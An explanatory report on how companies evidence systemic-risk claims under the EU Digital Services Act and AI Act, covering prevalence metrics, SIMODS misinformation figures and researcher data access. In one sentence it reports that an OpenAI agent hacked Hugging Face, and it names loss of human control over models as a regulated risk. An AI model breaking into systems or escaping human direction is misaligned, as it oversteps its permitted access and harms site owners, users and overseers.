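# Evidence for systemic risk claims about online platforms and frontier AI models

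## What the two EU laws ask companies to show

Two European Union laws require technology companies to assess "systemic risk", which in both means roughly large-scale harm to the public. The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, applies to online services and places its strictest duties on the largest platforms and search engines. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, includes rules for the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models. Under both laws, companies first assess their own risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these assessments and can impose fines.

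An assessment of this kind consists of risk claims, which are statements that a service or model does, or does not, create a given harm with some likelihood and severity. "Shoppers on our site rarely see dangerous products" is a risk claim, and so is "this model gives no real help to someone making a weapon". Palumbo's *Systemic risk management as an emerging regulatory approach in EU digital legislation* treats the two regimes as one distinctive way of regulating. That fits the procedure well enough but fits the evidence less well, because a company that runs a shop and a company that trains a model have very different things to measure.

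### The Digital Services Act

According to the European Commission's *The Digital Services Act*, the DSA covers marketplaces, social networks, app stores and travel sites, among others. A service enters the top tier when it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and the Commission designates it. The legal text published by the Council of the EU counts anyone who views something on the service as a user, even if they don't click or buy anything. So before the company writes anything about risk, its designation already establishes that a great many people see what the service shows.

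Article 34 contains the duty to assess. At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks, the company must examine the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service. The article has no definition of systemic risk. It has four categories instead:

- the dissemination of illegal content, which includes the sale of dangerous or counterfeit products;
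- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

The last three categories cover "actual or foreseeable" effects, so a platform cannot wait for damage to occur before it assesses the risk. The first category, the spread of illegal content, lacks that phrase. The spread is itself the listed risk, whether or not anyone can show that it hurt someone, so this category is by far the easiest of the four to document.

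The company has to consider the severity and probability of each risk. Recital 79 (recitals are the numbered explanations that precede a law's articles) gives some factors for judging severity, such as how many people an effect could reach, whether it is irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. The law sets no scale and no level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. The standard of evidence is equally loose. Recital 90 refers to the "best available information and scientific insights" and suggests surveys, focus groups and round tables with the people most affected. Article 34 does not require a platform to run an experiment or publish a margin of error.

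The firmest requirement for evidence is that platforms keep the documents behind each assessment for at least three years and give them, on request, to the Commission or to the national regulator where the company has its EU base. Under Recital 85, these documents include the underlying data and the results of algorithm tests.

### The AI Act

The AI Act defines systemic risk. In the European Commission's copy of *Article 3*, "risk" is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other firms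 build on the models.

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced models have shown, so the threshold rises as models improve. A systemic risk must also be "specific" to these capabilities. Read literally, this excludes a danger that much weaker models pose equally, and a company that wants to argue this needs evidence about other models as well as its own.

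Because capability is hard to observe directly, the act uses training computation as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can classify a model on other grounds. In a recital, reproduced in an annotated online copy of the act kept by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lawmakers express the hope that such thresholds will be "strong predictors" of capabilities and of the associated risk. The thresholds may well predict capabilities better than risk. Training computation measures what a model might be able to do, whereas the number of users, which the DSA relies on, measures contact with the public.

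Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* has the duties that follow, which have applied since August 2025. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models;
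- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The AI Act requires a model provider to test its model, but Article 34 of the DSA places no equivalent duty on platforms. A platform largely chooses its own methods for assessing risk. Algorithm testing appears only in Article 35, as one of the mitigation measures a platform may take.

Article 55 does not settle what to test for. Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110* has a long list of possible risks, from major accidents and self-replicating models to bias and disinformation, and some of it covers the same ground as the DSA. The Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary code of July 2025, is narrower. Companies that sign it must always assess four specified risks:

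- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, chiefly help with making or using such weapons;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with attacks on computer systems;
- harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

Signatories also have to look for further risks. A company that does not sign the code must satisfy the Commission by "alternative adequate means" until the EU publishes a formal technical standard.

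In *Regulating Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Carey (2025) objects that "systemic risk" in the AI Act is a proxy for not knowing what general-purpose AI models will do. The term comes from finance, where the 2008 crisis showed how one failure spreads to others. Carey calls the risks of general-purpose models speculative and diffuse by comparison, and argues that the act leaves companies to decide much of what the term covers. The claim that the risks are speculative is somewhat weaker since July 2026, when an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. One break-in is far from harm across a society, but it means offensive hacking is no longer purely speculative. Carey's point about how much the act leaves to companies still stands.

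### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation postpones the duties for "high-risk" AI systems (a separate category covering uses such as recruitment), bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, and simplifies paperwork for smaller firms. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the rules for general-purpose models stay in place. The definition of systemic risk and the four duties of Article 55 are unchanged, and the regulation does not amend the DSA.

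The amendment does affect services that fall under both laws. Some AI products are built into very large platforms, and others may themselves count as platforms or search engines. ChatGPT's search feature, for example, has passed 45 million EU users by OpenAI's own count. The media research centre CMPF points out that even before the amendment, the AI Act contained a presumption that risk management under the DSA would suffice for models inside such services, unless significant further risks appeared. Recital 32 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) now makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for examining these AI systems. Under the same recital, regulators may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

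### The links of a risk claim

A claim about systemic risk has four links. The hazard is whatever could do damage, such as a product listing or a model's skill at finding software flaws. Exposure is contact between the hazard and the people it could hurt or, if the hazard is a tool, the people who could use it to hurt others. Harm is the damage itself. Attribution is the part of the damage that would not have happened without the service or model. Each law's duties focus much more on some links than on others, though neither law sets the links out in this form.

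| Link | Unsafe toys on a marketplace | A model's help with a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The site lists magnetic toys whose parts a child can swallow | The model can correct mistakes in laboratory work on a dangerous virus |
| Exposure | Shoppers see and buy the toys | Someone who means harm gets that help despite the safeguards |
| Harm | Children are injured | An outbreak follows |
| Attribution | Families would not have bought the toys elsewhere, or the site's recommendations steered them there | The attacker would have failed with the internet, textbooks or another model |

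The marketplace has good evidence for the middle of its chain because it logs views and sales. Another article of the DSA also requires it to warn consumers who bought an illegal product in the previous six months, if it has their contact details. Its evidence of the hazard is less complete. It must make reasonable efforts to check listings at random against official databases of illegal products, but these checks find only what an authority has already flagged. Because injuries happen in people's homes, hospitals and product-safety authorities are more likely than the marketplace to record them. On attribution, Article 34 requires the company to examine whether and how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and data practices influence the risk, which requires causal evidence beyond a count of listings.

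For AI models, the law's most detailed requirement concerns the hazard. Evaluations and adversarial tests show what a model can do under test conditions, possibly before the public has used it. Exposure is harder to establish. The provider may have logs of conversations, but it is difficult to infer users' intentions from them, and there may be no logs at all once a model is available for download. The duty to report serious incidents covers harm. Its definition includes events that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly", so reporting does not have to wait until the cause is settled. Attribution requires a comparison, because Recital 110 refers to the ways in which "barriers to entry can be lowered", and showing that a barrier is lower requires knowing how high it was before.

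Attributing harm to a model is also complicated because the AI Act separates the model from the AI system, meaning the product that someone builds around it, and harm usually arises through the product. Carey sees a blind spot because the systemic-risk duties apply to the model, while many of the systems that use it escape close oversight. The 2026 amendment gives the AI Office exclusive supervision, with some exceptions, over systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. It leaves the problem largely unchanged for products that unrelated firms build.

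This difference in evidence comes from timing, not from the wording of the two laws, which both cover foreseeable effects as well as actual ones. Platform evidence usually starts from exposure that has already occurred, and the dispute is over how it affected people. With models, the evidence usually starts from a hazard that may never lead to harm, and the dispute is over whether the remaining steps toward harm would occur.

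### When others can check a claim

Two statistical terms come up in nearly all of this evidence. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the treatment is the likely cause.

If reviewers judge 50 of 10,000 randomly chosen views on a platform to be harmful, the estimated rate is 0.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.36% to 0.64%. The interval accounts only for sampling error. The true rate may lie far outside it if the reviewers cannot recognise the harmful material or the company has defined it narrowly.

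Rare events cause a different difficulty, because a short period without an attack is weak evidence of safety. If attacks of some kind occur independently at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. Three years without an attack would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of almost one a year, because e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05. The evidence is even weaker for a model released last spring.

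A claim is checkable to the extent that someone other than the company can test it. Four questions bring this out:

1. Can someone else get the data or the system?
2. Can they repeat the measurement?
3. Is there an outcome to compare it with?
4. Can a regulator compel what is missing?

The answers often differ. For instance, anyone may be able to buy access to a chatbot but still be unable to repeat the provider's test, because the provider tested a version without safeguards or has since replaced the model. For the toys, the company holds the sales data, but injuries do occur and somebody records at least some of them, so people can notice if an estimate of the danger is wrong. It may never be possible to check an estimate of the chance of an engineered outbreak against an outcome.

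Both laws, as written, are fairly strong on the fourth question. The Commission can request the documents behind a platform's assessment, and, as Stan reports, the AI Office has been able to demand access to frontier models since 2 August 2026. But documents contain only what the company chose to measure. Confidentiality rules also cover everything the Commission obtains under Article 55, including trade secrets, so a regulator may be able to check claims about a model that others cannot.

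## Counting harmful content: prevalence metrics and other platform figures

The standard measure of exposure to harmful content is prevalence, the share of all content views that go to material in a given harmful category. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes prevalence figures for several kinds of banned content. YouTube publishes a single figure, the violative view rate. According to *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), Snap was the only other company known to publish such figures at the time.

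### From a sample of views to a percentage

Nobody can review billions of views by hand, so a prevalence figure is always an estimate. A platform arrives at it in four steps:

1. It draws a random sample of the views in some period, usually a quarter.
2. Reviewers look at the content behind each view and decide whether it breaks a particular policy.
3. The platform divides the number of violating views in the sample by the total number of views in the sample.
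4. It reports a range around the result to allow for sampling error.

As a formula, with *x* for the violating views in the sample and *n* for all the views in it:

prevalence = *x* / *n*

Google describes much the same procedure for YouTube in its *Transparency Report*. YouTube's rate excludes spam and combines violations of all other rules into one number, whereas Meta reports each policy area separately.

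Platforms sample views because posts differ so much in reach. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) gives the example of a piece of hate speech seen a million times in 10 minutes, which the company considers far worse than one seen 10 times in 30 minutes. A random sample of posts would give the two equal weight. Facebook (2019) compares prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The analogy is fair for exposure, but prevalence, like a concentration, doesn't measure who was harmed.

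Because violations are rare, most of a simple random sample is harmless, and reviewing it is expensive. A platform can use its reviewers more efficiently by sampling suspicious-looking views more often, then weighting each view in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Done properly, this keeps the estimate unbiased. For the rarest categories, reviewers may find no violations in a whole day's sample, and an upper limit is then more informative than an estimate of zero.

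### A worked example

Meta's *Q3 One Pager* (2022) put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook at 0.08% for the third quarter of 2022, or 8 views in every 10,000. If a platform got that result by reviewing 10,000 views and finding 8 violations, the small number of violations would make the 95% confidence interval wide, from about 0.03% to 0.16%. For a service with 50 billion views in the quarter, the estimate would be about 40 million violating views, with an interval of about 17 million to 79 million.

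Companies prefer the percentage to the total. The NZ Herald reported that when YouTube first published its rate, it declined to disclose how many times people had watched violating videos because it thought a percentage gave better context. The percentage is right for comparing quarters or services of different sizes, but the total matters more for judging how many people a harm could reach, which is one of the DSA's factors for severity.

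Now suppose that the reviewers wrongly flag 0.05% of harmless views, or one in 2,000. In a sample of 10,000 that produces about 5 false alarms, so about 5 of the 8 "violations" may be errors. Suppose they also catch only 80% of true violations. The corrected estimate is then:

true prevalence = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

= (0.0008 − 0.0005) / (0.8 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0004

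The corrected figure is 0.04%, half the original. Missed violations lower the measured figure and false alarms raise it, but false alarms have a much larger effect because harmless views outnumber violating ones by more than a thousand to one. Applying the same formula to the ends of the sampling interval gives a range from zero to about 0.13%, so this sample could not rule out that every flagged view was a mistake.

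Labelling more views narrows the range around a prevalence estimate but doesn't correct for labelling errors. Meta's published ranges are often just 0.01 percentage points wide. To get a 95% interval from 0.07% to 0.08%, a platform would need to label over a million views in a simple random sample, or fewer with well-chosen weighting. But with the error rates above, a million labelled views would still give an estimate near 0.08% when the truth was 0.04%.

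Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a check for labelling errors in a related metric, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct. Two people review some samples, and a third breaks ties. Meta expects that such errors will usually have little effect. That is plausible for a share of around 90%, but much less so for prevalence, where one error in 2,000 can account for most of the result.

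In late 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work. If the new labels are right, the old ones missed roughly a third of the violating views, far more than the old range allowed for.

### The companies' case and who writes the policy

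The companies have a good argument for prevalence, which is that it counts their failures. Facebook used to emphasise its "proactive rate", the share of removed content that it found before any user reported it, which had reached 97% for hate speech. Facebook (2021) conceded that the proactive rate doesn't measure what the company misses, and called prevalence its most important metric. It also said that it uses prevalence internally, which makes it less likely that the number is only for publicity. YouTube had also tracked its own prevalence figure for years before publishing it. YouTube (2021) reported that violating videos received 0.16–0.18% of views in the last quarter of 2020, down by over 70% from three years earlier.

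Outsiders have had some opportunity to check how Meta measures harmful content. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) describes an advisory group that received confidential details of how the company samples and labels content. A later assessment, outlined in Meta's *CSER 02 Assessment Scope* (2022), covered the controls on collecting, moving and adding up the data. Reviews like these can find faults that nobody outside the company could see. Meta also keeps a public log of its errors, *Corrections and adjustments* (2024). In one entry, it raises its estimate of the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020 from 0.05–0.06% to about 0.07%. Another entry describes a bug that let irrelevant data into the samples but had no significant effect on the results.

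None of this addresses the main objection, which is that the company writes the policy it measures itself against. If it stops banning some kind of post, those posts leave the numerator and prevalence falls, while users see exactly what they saw before. Conversely, Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* explains that stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised the violative view rate in 2025, although adopting those rules didn't make YouTube more dangerous.

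Meta loosened its content policies in January 2025 and afterwards took down less content. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Meta reported that prevalence was largely unchanged in most areas. But prevalence counts only content that breaks the current rules, so users could still be seeing more of what the old rules prohibited. Meta could test this by labelling one sample under both sets of rules and publishing both results.

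The figures are still useful where the policy is fairly stable, and they don't always reflect well on the company. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook was 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 and 0.09% a quarter later. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, about three times the level 18 months earlier. Meta's explanations have included more sharing of such content, its own efforts to make fewer enforcement mistakes and, most recently, "real world events". All of these may be true, but the metric can't be used to separate their effects, because it counts war footage the same way whether it spreads because of a war or because the filters are weaker.

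Over the first half of 2026, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits the large language models it now uses to catch violations. But in March 2026 Meta also announced that it would use AI tools to measure prevalence, starting with its next reports, so some of the fall could come from the change in measurement.

Prevalence is also an average, and Meta's figures are global. A rate of 0.08% could mean that everyone occasionally sees something harmful or that a small group, perhaps of teenagers, sees a great deal of it. An assessment of the risk to minors in the EU therefore needs more than a global average. The Commission has already faulted the marketplace AliExpress for relying on a single metric.

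### SIMODS, an independent measurement

The SIMODS project (Structural Indicators to Monitor Online Disinformation Scientifically) measures the prevalence of misinformation using a definition that no platform wrote. The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback leads the project with other fact-checkers and researchers at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, with funding from the European Media and Information Fund. The latest wave, reported in Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain during October 2025. A post counts as misinformation if it states or clearly implies a verifiably false or misleading claim that may cause public harm, whatever the poster's intention.

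The researchers asked all six platforms for a random sample of posts, and only LinkedIn provided one. On the other five, they searched for posts using about 100 keywords per language on five topics: the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half the keywords were neutral, such as "migrants", and the rest were either ambiguous or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". The searches and LinkedIn's sample together produced about 3.3 million posts with 18 billion views.

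The researchers used a language model to filter out irrelevant material, then drew 500 posts for each platform in each country, 12,000 in all. They weighted the draw by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be chosen as one with 10,000. This amounts to sampling views, as Meta and YouTube do.

Professional fact-checkers then labelled each post. A second fact-checker independently labelled a fifth of them and agreed with the first 85% of the time. Many of the disagreements were over whether a post was credible or merely unverifiable, a category that consists mostly of opinion. The formula for prevalence is:

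prevalence = misinformation / (misinformation + credible posts + unverifiable posts)

The numerator and denominator both exclude entertainment, sport and other irrelevant posts. They also exclude "borderline" posts, which support a misleading narrative without an outright falsehood, and abusive posts. Science Feedback adds borderline and abusive posts to both for a broader measure of "problematic" content.

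| Platform | Misinformation, October 2025 (95% interval) | Problematic content |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% (22.6–27.5%) | 43.2% |
| Facebook | 14.9% (13.2–16.8%) | 33.6% |
| YouTube | 12.3% (10.6–13.9%) | 27.0% |
| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2%) | 31.8% |
| Instagram | 7.7% (6.5–9.2%) | 16.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% (0.5–1.5%) | 4.1% |

Health claims made up 43% of the misinformation, more than any other topic. The prevalence of misinformation also varied a lot between countries. On TikTok, it was about 39% in France and 17% in Spain, a difference that a global average would hide.

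The project also compared accounts that repeatedly post misinformation with credible ones. Per post and per follower, the low-credibility accounts received about 11 times as many likes, comments and shares on YouTube, 10 times as many on X and twice as many on TikTok. There was no significant difference on LinkedIn. Science Feedback regards this "misinformation premium" as an indicator of algorithmic amplification. The premium may reflect amplification, but followers of such accounts might also be keener to react, and the ratio cannot separate the two effects. The ratio falls to about five on both YouTube and X when it is based on views instead of reactions.

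The differences between platforms are large enough that they are probably real. The levels are less certain, mainly because of the keywords. When the fact-checkers compiled the list, they dropped any ambiguous or misinformation-related term if its first 20 search results contained no viral misinformation. This is a sensible way to find misinformation, but it raises the measured share. Some of the project's own researchers reanalysed the first wave, from spring 2025, by repeatedly resampling the keywords (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*). They found that the choice of keywords can add more uncertainty than the sampling of posts does. The intervals in the table are too narrow because they don't include this uncertainty.

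Between the two waves, prevalence rose from about 20% to 25% on TikTok and from about 8.5% to 12% on YouTube, and it changed little elsewhere. The keyword framework stayed the same, so any bias in it should affect both waves similarly, which makes the trend somewhat more reliable than the levels. But TikTok and YouTube are also the two platforms that gave the researchers access to official data interfaces for the second wave, whereas the researchers seem to have relied on search functions and third-party tools there for the first. A change in collection method could therefore explain part of the increase.

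### Why the two sets of figures differ so much

The SIMODS figure for YouTube is about 70 times the violative view rate that YouTube reported for late 2020, but the two figures have different denominators. YouTube's rate is a share of all views, including those of music, games and football, whereas the SIMODS figure is a share of views of posts on five contentious topics.

If those topics accounted for 1.4% of YouTube's views, misinformation at the SIMODS rate would make up 0.17% of all views, the same as YouTube's rate for all violations combined. If they accounted for 10%, it would make up more than 1%. Outsiders can't convert the SIMODS rate into a share of all views because only YouTube could calculate what share of views those topics account for.

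The numerators differ as well. SIMODS counts claims such as "lemon detoxifies the body", which a company's rules may well allow. A low violative view rate and a high SIMODS figure can both be correct if the rules allow much of what fact-checkers consider harmful. The SIMODS definition is arguably more relevant to a risk assessment under the DSA, because the law concerns effects on public health and civic discourse rather than compliance with a company's own terms.

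Weak enforcement probably explains some of the gap too. Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation* describes a test in which the organisation and the Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es reported more than 300 climate misinformation videos to the two platforms. YouTube never answered, and TikTok restricted only a small minority of the videos. The fact-checkers chose the videos themselves, so the test gives no rate for either platform as a whole. It does suggest that a company's reviewers may see no violation where fact-checkers do. If the same happens in a prevalence sample, the published figure will be too low.

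TikTok reported "proactively" removing more than 98% of videos that violated its integrity policies in the second half of 2025, a period that includes the SIMODS wave. Facebook had called this kind of proactive rate inadequate four years earlier. The 98% figure is compatible with the 25% figure because TikTok can count only the violations it has identified. A misleading video that it never noticed, or never considered a violation, doesn't lower the rate.

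### Counts without a denominator

Many of the figures platforms publish are totals. TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok*. The figure covers videos, live streams, advertisements, product listings and, for the first time, comments, so it can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Even if the same types of content were counted each time, a rise in removals could mean that TikTok had become better at finding violations, which would suggest lower risk, that it had stricter rules, or that users were posting more harmful material, which would suggest higher risk.

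Meta's figures for fake accounts show why removal counts should be read alongside prevalence estimates. Meta (2026) reported acting against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It also estimated that fake accounts rose from about 4% to 5% of the people active on Facebook each day, so they became more common even as Meta removed more of them. The removal counts alone would have suggested that enforcement had greatly improved. For scam advertisements, Meta gives only the number removed, 159 million in 2025, so readers can't tell whether they became more or less common.

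Error rates also depend on the denominator. Meta reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. It also reported that, by mid-2026, about 91% of its enforcement actions on Facebook were correct, which means that about 9% were mistakes. Both figures measure the same kind of error, the first as a share of everything posted and the second as a share of what Meta acted on. The second is more relevant to someone whose post has been removed.

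The largest collection of counts is the DSA Transparency Database. When online platforms remove or restrict content, the DSA requires them to give users a "statement of reasons" and send a copy to this public database, run by the Commission. One record from May 2026, TikTok's *Statement of reason details* (2026), lists the platform's name, the date, the type of restriction, the rule the content broke (a ban on misinformation) and an explanation. It also records that TikTok acted on its own initiative rather than because of a complaint.

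Researchers can use such records to study which rules platforms cite and how they enforce them, but not to calculate prevalence. The database has no entries for harmful content that stayed up and doesn't record how many people saw an item before its removal.

TikTok's figures on AI-generated video have the same weakness. In its 2026 risk assessment under the DSA, TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, point out that it is unclear whether this is all the synthetic content on the platform. TikTok labelled nearly all such videos if users posted 80 million, but missed most if they posted 500 million. Earlier, TikTok (2025) had counted 8.7 million videos labelled by their creators and about 5.5 million labelled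 automatically. If the figures are comparable, the automatic share of labels rose from under 40% to 70%, but either better detection or a large increase in synthetic video that creators didn't label would produce that change.

Two outside measurements do have denominators, though for narrower groups of videos. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kapwing, a video-editing software company, examined 10,742 TikTok videos shown to new accounts and classed 59% as AI-generated junk. New accounts have no viewing history, so established users' feeds may look quite different.

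In the SIMODS sample, AI-generated images or video appeared in 24% of the misinformation on TikTok and 19% on YouTube. Across all six platforms, only 16.5% of this AI-generated misinformation had a visible label. Science Feedback also reports labelling rates of 14% on TikTok and less than 2% on every other platform, but these can't be right as described, because the overall rate can't be higher than the rate on every platform. The overall figure suggests that most synthetic misinformation is unlabelled, though creators who intend to mislead are presumably the least likely to label their work. For synthetic video in general, TikTok could estimate the missing denominator, total views of AI-generated videos, with the method Meta and YouTube already use. Reviewers would check a random sample of views to see how many are of AI-generated videos and how many of those have a label.

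## Researcher access to platforms and what studies have found

Much outside research on platforms, including the SIMODS project, lacks data that only the companies hold. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a right to data from very large platforms and search engines. Paragraph 12 covers public data, which is anything a visitor can see on the service, such as posts and their like counts. Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, such as records of which users saw a post.

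Researchers can also study a platform without its cooperation by collecting data that users donate, running test accounts, or using browser extensions that record or rearrange feeds. Rearranging feeds is especially useful because it lets researchers run experiments on how the content people see affects them.

### Public data and the fine on X

Researchers used to get much of their data from platforms that offered it voluntarily. Boutopoulou (2026) explains in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online* that this has become less common. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data interface for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024. Since 2023, Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act has legally required platforms to give researchers access to public data.

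Researchers apply directly to the platform. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request only the data they need to study systemic risks in the EU, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Both universities and nonprofit groups qualify. The platform must give access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible.

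In October 2025 AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, and others asked six large platforms for regular lists of their most-viewed content in EU countries, to share with more than 20 research organisations. These lists would show what large numbers of people see without exposing anyone's private data, but they would not show what a particular group, such as teenagers, sees.

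The best-documented case of a platform obstructing this kind of access is X. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, attribute €40 million of that to failures over researcher access. They draw on the Commission's written decision, which a US congressional committee published in January 2026. According to the decision:

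- X had no defined process for assessing applications in the first five months of the duty, and approved none;
- in May 2024, it accepted just 4.7% of applications;
- three employees assessed the applications, all part-time;
- X repeatedly took more than a month to answer applicants, but gave them two weeks to answer its own questions.

Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, which had tried and failed to get data from X, and Seiling coordinates a project that collects researchers' experiences with Article 40. Neither is neutral, but the figures are the Commission's, and some are from X's internal documents.

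The reasons X gave for rejecting researchers are stronger evidence of obstruction than a low acceptance rate, since many applicants might be unqualified. X turned down researchers because they were outside the EU or had no institutional affiliation, and it argued that studying how bad actors use X is not research into systemic risk. The Commission rejected all of these grounds. It accepts, for instance, that a study of election manipulation worldwide can qualify if it helps to explain the risk to European elections.

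The Commission also decided that X may not use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from scraping (automatically copying public pages). Scraping helps researchers check a platform's claims because they can compare what visitors see with the data from the official interface, which returns only what the company has built it to return.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. X promised free access to public data, faster screening of applications and new terms that let eligible researchers scrape data, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient because of its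 audit measures. In response, the Commission clarified several points for X. It is too early to say whether researchers are better off.

Other platforms have had trouble meeting the same duty. AliExpress made binding commitments on public data in June 2025, and that October the Commission preliminarily found TikTok and Meta in breach.

### Non-public data under Article 40(4)

Platforms hold far more data than they display, including which users saw a post, how the ranking system scored it and what the company learned from its own tests. Researchers can request this data under Article 40(4), but the Digital Services Coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base has to vet them first. Each EU country has a coordinator, which is the regulator that supervises the DSA there. For most of the largest platforms, the coordinator that decides is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún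 na Meán.

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* summarises the seven criteria that applicants must meet. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must show that they can protect the data, that they need the data requested for the length of time requested, and that the project will add to knowledge of systemic risks or of measures against them. They must also commit to publishing the results free of charge.

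A delegated act (a follow-up law that fills in details) by the European Commission sets out most of the procedure:

| Step | Who acts or decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher applies through an EU portal | The researcher, who may apply to the regulator at home or in the platform's country | None |
| Home regulator gives an initial opinion, if the application went there | Home regulator; the opinion isn't binding | Included in the next step |
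| Regulator sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data, or refuses the application | Regulator in the platform's country | 80 working days, with extensions in justified cases |
| Platform may ask for changes to the request | Regulator in the platform's country | 30 days in all |
| Platform may ask for mediation | Regulator may decline, and its earlier decision stands if mediation fails | 5 working days to ask, 20 to start and 40 to mediate |
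| Platform gives access | Platform, on the regulator's conditions | The date in the reasoned request |

Seiling, Ohme and colleagues (2025), in *Time To Deliver*, add up the limits to get a maximum of 175 working days:

80 + 30 + (5 + 20 + 40) = 175

That is a little over eight months, but the 30 days for changes are calendar days, or roughly 21 working days, which would bring the total down to about 166 working days. More importantly, the process can take longer, because the regulator can extend the first 80 days for as long as it can justify. The law firm Matheson notes that a platform that thinks a researcher is entitled to no data may also challenge the request in the Irish courts.

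A platform can ask for changes to a data access request on two grounds: it doesn't have the data, or access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, including trade secrets. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency says that commercial considerations should normally affect how researchers get the data rather than prevent them from getting it. For example, the regulator might require researchers to work in a secure environment that they can't copy data out of.

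Applicants also have to describe data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but the catalogues need not be complete. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine* (Bruns, 2026), a conference report, says that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, considers the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial so far. This is a weakness in the procedure because applicants must show that the specific data they request is necessary.

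### Ten months without an approval

The process opened at the end of October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, most of them for data from social media platforms. In *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026), a Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access, but thought regulators were getting closer to granting it.

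*If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, describes in detail the rejection of their team's request for TikTok data. The team wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams spread political content on TikTok around the 2024 Romanian presidential election. They asked for posts by hashtag and account, and for non-public data such as reshares outside TikTok, content that users had reported and internal moderation guidelines. They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025 and received the Irish regulator's refusal on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days.

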